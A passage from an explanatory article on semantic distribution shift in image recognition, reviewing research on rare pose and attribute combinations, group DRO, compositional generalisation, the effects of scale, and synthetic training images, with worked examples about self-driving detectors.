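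Video makes the problem worse because neighbouring frames show the same scene. If each overturned truck stays in view for 100 frames, a rate of one frame per million means one truck per 100 million frames, so a million frames would have only a 1% chance of including one.

Rare combinations are also common as a group. If 1,000 of them each appear in one image per million, a training set of a million images will lack about 370. A car will then encounter one of the missing combinations about once every 2,700 images.

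Even very large collections have such gaps. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) counted which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images. Most pairings never occurred, and plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or absent. The count slightly exaggerates the problem, because it includes implausible pairings such as "electric cheese", and because a picture can show a tiny seat without the caption mentioning its size.

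### Retraining on thirty objects

A 3D renderer can produce poses that are missing from the training data. Alcorn and colleagues found that an image classifier failed on most random poses of 30 familiar objects. They then added 1,300 misclassified images of each object to the ImageNet photographs and trained AlexNet on the combined set. They tested it on new random poses of the same 30 objects and of seven others, each a different 3D model of a type of object already in the training set.

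| Median share of random poses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, 30 training objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Errors, seven other objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |
| Errors with over 70% confidence, training objects | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Errors with over 70% confidence, other objects | 48.2% | 33.3% |

The network learned to recognise these 30 objects from almost any angle, but this hardly helped it recognise other objects of the same kind. A carmaker that trained a detector on renderings of one truck in every position could get an excellent score on that truck and still miss most other trucks.

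The training set made this outcome likely. Alcorn and colleagues put the misclassified pictures into 30 new categories instead of adding them to the existing ones, so the network never had to learn that a tilted school bus and an upright one belong together. All the new pictures also had a plain grey background. The team suggests that the network may have used this background to separate the new categories from the original 1,000, and then told the 30 objects apart by some feature other than their shape.

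The experiment therefore shows that one way of adding rare poses fails, but others might work. A better version would give the tilted bus its ordinary label, vary the background and include many bus designs. Alcorn and colleagues thought many more objects might help, but no large public set of high-quality 3D models existed at the time.

### More pairings from the same number of images

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, tested whether more varied training data helps when the amount of data stays the same. They arranged each dataset as a grid, with categories as rows and viewpoints as columns. They held out one cell from every row and column for testing, then trained networks on different numbers of the remaining cells.

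The iLab-2M dataset has photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. Its six categories and six viewpoints make 36 pairings. Every training set had 70,000 images, so one with 18 pairings had about 3,900 images of each pairing, and one with 30 had about 2,300. The Biased-Cars dataset has computer-generated street scenes with five car models seen from five ranges of angle.

With more pairings in the training data, the networks did substantially better on unseen pairings. They did somewhat worse on familiar ones, because each had fewer training examples. A team that tested only on familiar pairings could therefore reject the training set that works better on unseen ones.

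The team started with the training viewpoints nearest the test viewpoints and added increasingly distant ones. Accuracy on the unseen pairings still rose, so a smaller distance between training and test viewpoints can't explain why more pairings help.

The networks had to name both the category and the viewpoint, and the main score combines the two. Accuracy on the category alone did not always rise. The Biased-Cars test is also easier in one respect than Alcorn and colleagues' test on other objects, because the model of car is familiar. A network trained on a Ford Thunderbird seen from the front, for example, might have to recognise the same model from the side. Neither experiment tests an unfamiliar object in an unfamiliar position, such as an unfamiliar truck left in an unusual position by a crash.

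### Training for the worst group

More variety is no use to a team that can't get more pictures. An alternative is to keep the data and change what the training program tries to achieve. Ordinary training lowers the average error over all training pictures, so a group that makes up 2% of them has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

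$$f^* = \arg\min_f \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(y, f(x))\right]$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of pictures in group $g$, and the loss $\ell(y, f(x))$ measures how wrong the model's answer $f(x)$ is when the correct label is $y$. The goal is to find the model for which the highest average loss in any group is as small as possible.

Suppose a team can choose between two pedestrian detectors (the figures are again invented). Detector A is the one from the earlier example about a change of season.

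| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses people in summer clothing | 5% | 8% |
| Misses people in winter clothing | 40% | 15% |
| Average when 2% wear winter clothing | 5.7% | 8.1% |
| Worst group | 40% | 15% |
| Average when 90% wear winter clothing | 36.5% | 14.3% |

Ordinary training on the summer data selects A, because A's average miss rate is 5.7% and B's is 8.1%. Group DRO selects B, because B's worst-group miss rate is 15% and A's is 40%. B misses 24 more pedestrians per 1,000 than A in July and 222 fewer in January.

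B's average miss rate can't exceed 15%, whatever the proportions of the two groups, because 15% is the higher of its two miss rates. This limit holds only while those two rates stay the same, and a change to longer coats would raise the winter rate.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa and Hashimoto, 2019) identified a practical weakness in the method. Large networks can fit their training data perfectly. If a detector has memorised all 20 people in coats, its training loss is zero for both groups, so the formula can't improve it further, even though it may still miss a new person in a coat.

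Sagawa and Hashimoto therefore restrained the network, either by penalizing large weights unusually strongly or by stopping training early. With these restraints, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points in two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high.

### When nobody has labelled the coats

Group DRO needs to know which group each training picture belongs to. Few datasets record clothing, and a team can't label an attribute that it hasn't thought of. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and trained more than 10,000 models. (A different team built ImageNet-OOD.) In their main comparison, the methods had no subgroup labels, so Group DRO and similar methods treated each category as a group.

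The paper separates several kinds of change that semantic shift can involve. It also splits a network into the layers that extract features from the input and the final layer that turns those features into a label. The team trained each part on balanced data, with equal numbers from each group or, if group labels were missing, from each category. The figures below are improvements in worst-group accuracy over ordinary training, and the illustrative examples are not from the paper.

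| What differs between training and use | Example | Balancing the feature layers | Balancing the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute went with a category only in training | Chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| An attribute was rare in training | A few pedestrians in winter coats | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| An attribute was absent from training | No ankle-length coats at all | −0.4 | −0.4 |
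| A category was rare in training | Few trucks of any kind | −0.2 | +11.9 |

The gain is large only for misleading attributes and rare categories. It is small for rare attributes, the clearest case of an attribute difference, and there is no gain for absent attributes.

A formula in the paper helps explain the difference. It divides an image into core features $x_{core}$, which belong to the category, and attributes $a$, which can vary. The probability that a trained model gives to category $y$ then contains the factor

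$$\frac{P(a \mid y, x_{core})}{P(a \mid x_{core})}$$

If the training data show water only with boats, the numerator is zero for a truck in a lake, so the data count heavily against the correct label. For an attribute that never appeared with any category, the factor is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Changing the weights of training examples can't fix either case, because there are no examples of these combinations to reweight.

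Some individual results look better than these averages. On Living17, where the test animals are subtypes missing from training, the best method reached 33.1% on the worst group, compared with 27.7% for ordinary training. Three methods that reweight categories scored exactly the same as ordinary training there, probably because the categories were already equal in size. No method substantially improved results on every dataset with absent attributes.

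Missing subgroup labels matter less for deciding when to stop training, which determines the version of the model a team uses. Compared with the best possible choice, stopping when overall accuracy was highest lowered accuracy on the worst group by an average of 15 percentage points. Stopping when accuracy on the worst category was highest lowered it by only 1.8 points, and this rule needs no subgroup labels.

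The comparison also found that, on several datasets, models with higher accuracy on the worst group had lower precision, the share of a model's detections that are correct. Accuracy on the worst group does not measure this problem. Similarly, a pedestrian detector tuned for distant people in dark coats could start reporting posts as people, making the car brake unnecessarily.

### Cues that stay the same when clothes change

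A model can recognize an animal with a new coat without training examples of that coat if it relies on features that the coat doesn't affect. The gain from rebalancing the final layer suggests that networks often learn such features but don't use them properly. For example, the feature layers had presumably represented both the animal and the pasture, but the final layer gave too much weight to the pasture.

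Madan and colleagues looked for stable cues inside their networks. They measured how strongly each unit, or artificial neuron, responds to one category compared with the others (selectivity) and how little that response changes with viewpoint (invariance). Suppose a unit responds to the Thunderbird with a strength of 1.0 from the front and 0.6 from the side, and to other cars with an average strength of 0.2. Its average response to the Thunderbird is 0.8, so

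$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{0.8-0.2}{0.8+0.2} = 0.6, \qquad \text{invariance} = 1-(1.0-0.6) = 0.6$$

The team's overall score is the square root of the product, which is also 0.6 here. A unit that responded at full strength from the front and not at all from the side would have an invariance of 0 and therefore an overall score of 0.

These scores and accuracy on unseen pairings both rose as the training data included more pairings. The scores were also higher when the team used separate networks for category and viewpoint instead of a shared one. The separate networks did much better on unseen pairings, even with only an eighth as many neurons, while the shared network did as well or slightly better on familiar pairings. This correlation is evidence that stable units help, but the team did not show that adding or removing such units changes accuracy.

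Stable cues are therefore hard to learn without varied data. If everyone in the training pictures dresses alike, little in the training keeps a network from relying on clothing.

A designer can instead choose the cue, as in the survey's suggestion of detecting faces, though Ferreira and colleagues report no measurements of how well this works on people in unfamiliar clothes.

Pedestrians seen from behind are the clearest difficulty. Suppose a body detector finds 60% of people in winter clothing, while a face detector finds 90% of those who face the camera and nobody else. If half of the people face the camera, the face detector finds 45% overall, fewer than the body detector it was meant to improve on.

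Using both detectors is better. If their misses are independent, the pair finds $1 - 0.4 \times 0.1$, or 96%, of people facing the camera. It still finds only 60% of the others, such as someone walking along the road with their back to the car, so the total is 78%. If hoods and scarves halve the face detector's success rate, the total falls to 69%.

Distance reduces the gain further. A head is about an eighth of a person's height, so a pedestrian 80 pixels tall has a head of about 10 pixels. The face detector would also respond to faces on advertisements, the same problem as with a stop sign on a billboard. The outline of the head and shoulders might be a better cue, since it is visible from behind and above a long coat, although a hood changes it too.

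### Does scale solve the problem?

Developers of large models have mostly relied on more data and bigger networks, which could help with semantic shift. A larger dataset leaves out fewer combinations, and a larger model might learn to handle new combinations of familiar parts, an ability called compositional generalisation. A model with this ability could recognise an overturned truck after seeing upright trucks and overturned cars.

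Uselis and colleagues tested the second possibility by training networks from scratch on simple pictures with two labelled properties, such as colour and shape. In one experiment, each property had three values, and each value appeared in only one pairing. For example, all the squares might be red, all the circles blue and all the triangles green. After the team increased the number of training images fourfold, accuracy was nearly perfect on familiar pairings but still 60 to 80% lower on unseen ones, such as a red circle.

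This result is weaker evidence against scaling than it seems, because colour and shape never vary independently in the training data. A network that used only colour to answer both questions would make no mistakes in training, but it would label a red circle "red" and "square". Neither a million more red squares nor a better network would correct this error. Real datasets are rarely so extreme. They include trucks in many colours and poses, for example, even if few are lying on their sides.

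In the experiments that added new pairings, networks trained on fewer than 10% of the possible pairings did no better than chance on the rest. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 80% when training covered 25 to 75% of the pairings, and passed 90% on most of the datasets when it covered more than 75%. Adding new pairings therefore helped where adding more data had not, as Madan and colleagues also found.

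In the networks that did best, the internal description of a picture was close to a sum, with one part for each property. If $u$ stands for such a description, then

$$u(\text{truck, overturned}) = u(\text{truck, upright}) + u(\text{car, overturned}) - u(\text{car, upright})$$

The three descriptions on the right come from combinations the network has seen, so the final layer can recognise the one on the left without an example. Uselis and colleagues proved that if descriptions are exact sums and their parts are sufficiently independent, two pairings for each value are enough to classify every unseen pairing correctly. The networks needed far more pairings because they first had to learn to describe pictures this way.

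The existing models tested did better than networks trained from scratch. They included DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. With two pairings per value, the best of these models exceeded 90% for some properties, but none was perfect. CLIP was strongest on colour and DINOv2 on shape. All improved when the classifier built on top of them trained on more pairings.

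These small tests use sprites, coloured digits and rendered animals, and vary only two properties at once. The best version of each model was also chosen by its score on the test set, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

### Two familiar objects that never appeared together

The best evidence in favour of scale comes from real photographs. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP models on finding the right photograph for a caption and vice versa. For each model, they selected test items whose objects had all appeared in its training data, but never all together in one image.

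The models did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones when searching for photographs, but slightly worse when searching for captions. Success depended on how often each object had appeared on its own, summarised as the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies, which is $\sqrt{f_1 f_2}$ for two objects with frequencies $f_1$ and $f_2$.

Suppose trucks appear in a million training images and stretchers in 100. The geometric mean of the two counts is 10,000, the same as for two objects with 10,000 images each. Doubling the number of images of either object would raise the mean by about 41%, but this takes another million images for trucks and only 100 for stretchers. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore recommend balancing how often objects appear in a dataset, which takes far fewer new images than enlarging the whole dataset.

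Their results don't show whether CLIP could recognise an overturned truck. They tested which objects appear together, but not attributes, actions or positions. A search for "truck" and "stretcher" can succeed by finding pictures that contain both, without understanding how the two relate. The measure was also lenient, since a search counted as successful if the right item was among the first ten results.

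Some of the combinations may not have been new either. An object counted as present in a training image only if the caption named it and an automatic tagger found it, so a stretcher in the background that the caption didn't mention would not have been counted. An item with three objects also counted as new if the model had seen every pair of them but never all three together.

The two studies are compatible. Images from the web show most common objects in many surroundings, which is the variety that Uselis and colleagues found necessary. An object that appears more often has probably also appeared with more kinds of other objects, so we can't tell from frequency alone whether quantity or variety made the difference. The recent results on human-object interactions are also consistent with these findings, since new combinations of familiar verbs and objects caused much less trouble than new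 verbs.

More pretraining data also helped with neglected subgroups. *Change is Hard* reports consistent gains in worst-group accuracy when pretraining used the larger ImageNet-21K instead of the standard ImageNet, and again with SWAG, a network trained on billions of Instagram pictures. The larger datasets are also more varied, so the comparison doesn't show whether size or variety caused the gains.

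Scale is therefore only a partial solution to semantic shift. It clearly reduces failures, mostly when the parts are common and only their combination is new, but it does little when a part is itself rare. All the models in these experiments are smaller or older than the leading systems of 2026, so the size of the remaining gap in those systems is unknown.

### Generating the missing pictures

If variety matters more than quantity, a team could generate the combinations that its data lack. The evidence that this would help is indirect. Alcorn and colleagues trained a network on generated images of missing poses, but it recognised little beyond the 30 objects in its training data. Madan and colleagues got better results when their generated street scenes included more pairings, but they also tested on generated scenes, so the experiment does not show whether the gain would carry over to photographs.

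Wiedemer and colleagues included a CLIP model trained entirely on generated images from SynthCI-30M. The same relation held between the frequency of objects and success on new combinations, even though the test images were real photographs. Training on generated images can therefore help a model handle new combinations in real ones. Although SynthCI-30M was designed to cover diverse combinations, it lacked more of the test combinations than the collections of real images did.

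None of these experiments generated images of a specific missing combination and then tested the model on photographs of it. A direct test would compare three detectors on real photographs of overturned trucks. The first would be trained on ordinary street photographs, the second on the same photographs plus 10,000 generated pictures of upright trucks, and the third on the same photographs plus 10,000 generated pictures of overturned trucks. If the third beat the first but not the second, the benefit would come from the additional truck pictures and not from the unusual position.

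The trucks in the third set would have to vary in design, colour and background, or the detector could repeat AlexNet's shortcut. The images could come from a 3D renderer, which can turn a truck to any angle, or from an image generator, which learns from photographs that may include few overturned trucks. If the image generator draws wheels where the underside should be, the detector will learn that mistake. People can only generate combinations they have thought of, so a driving system would still need a monitor for the others.
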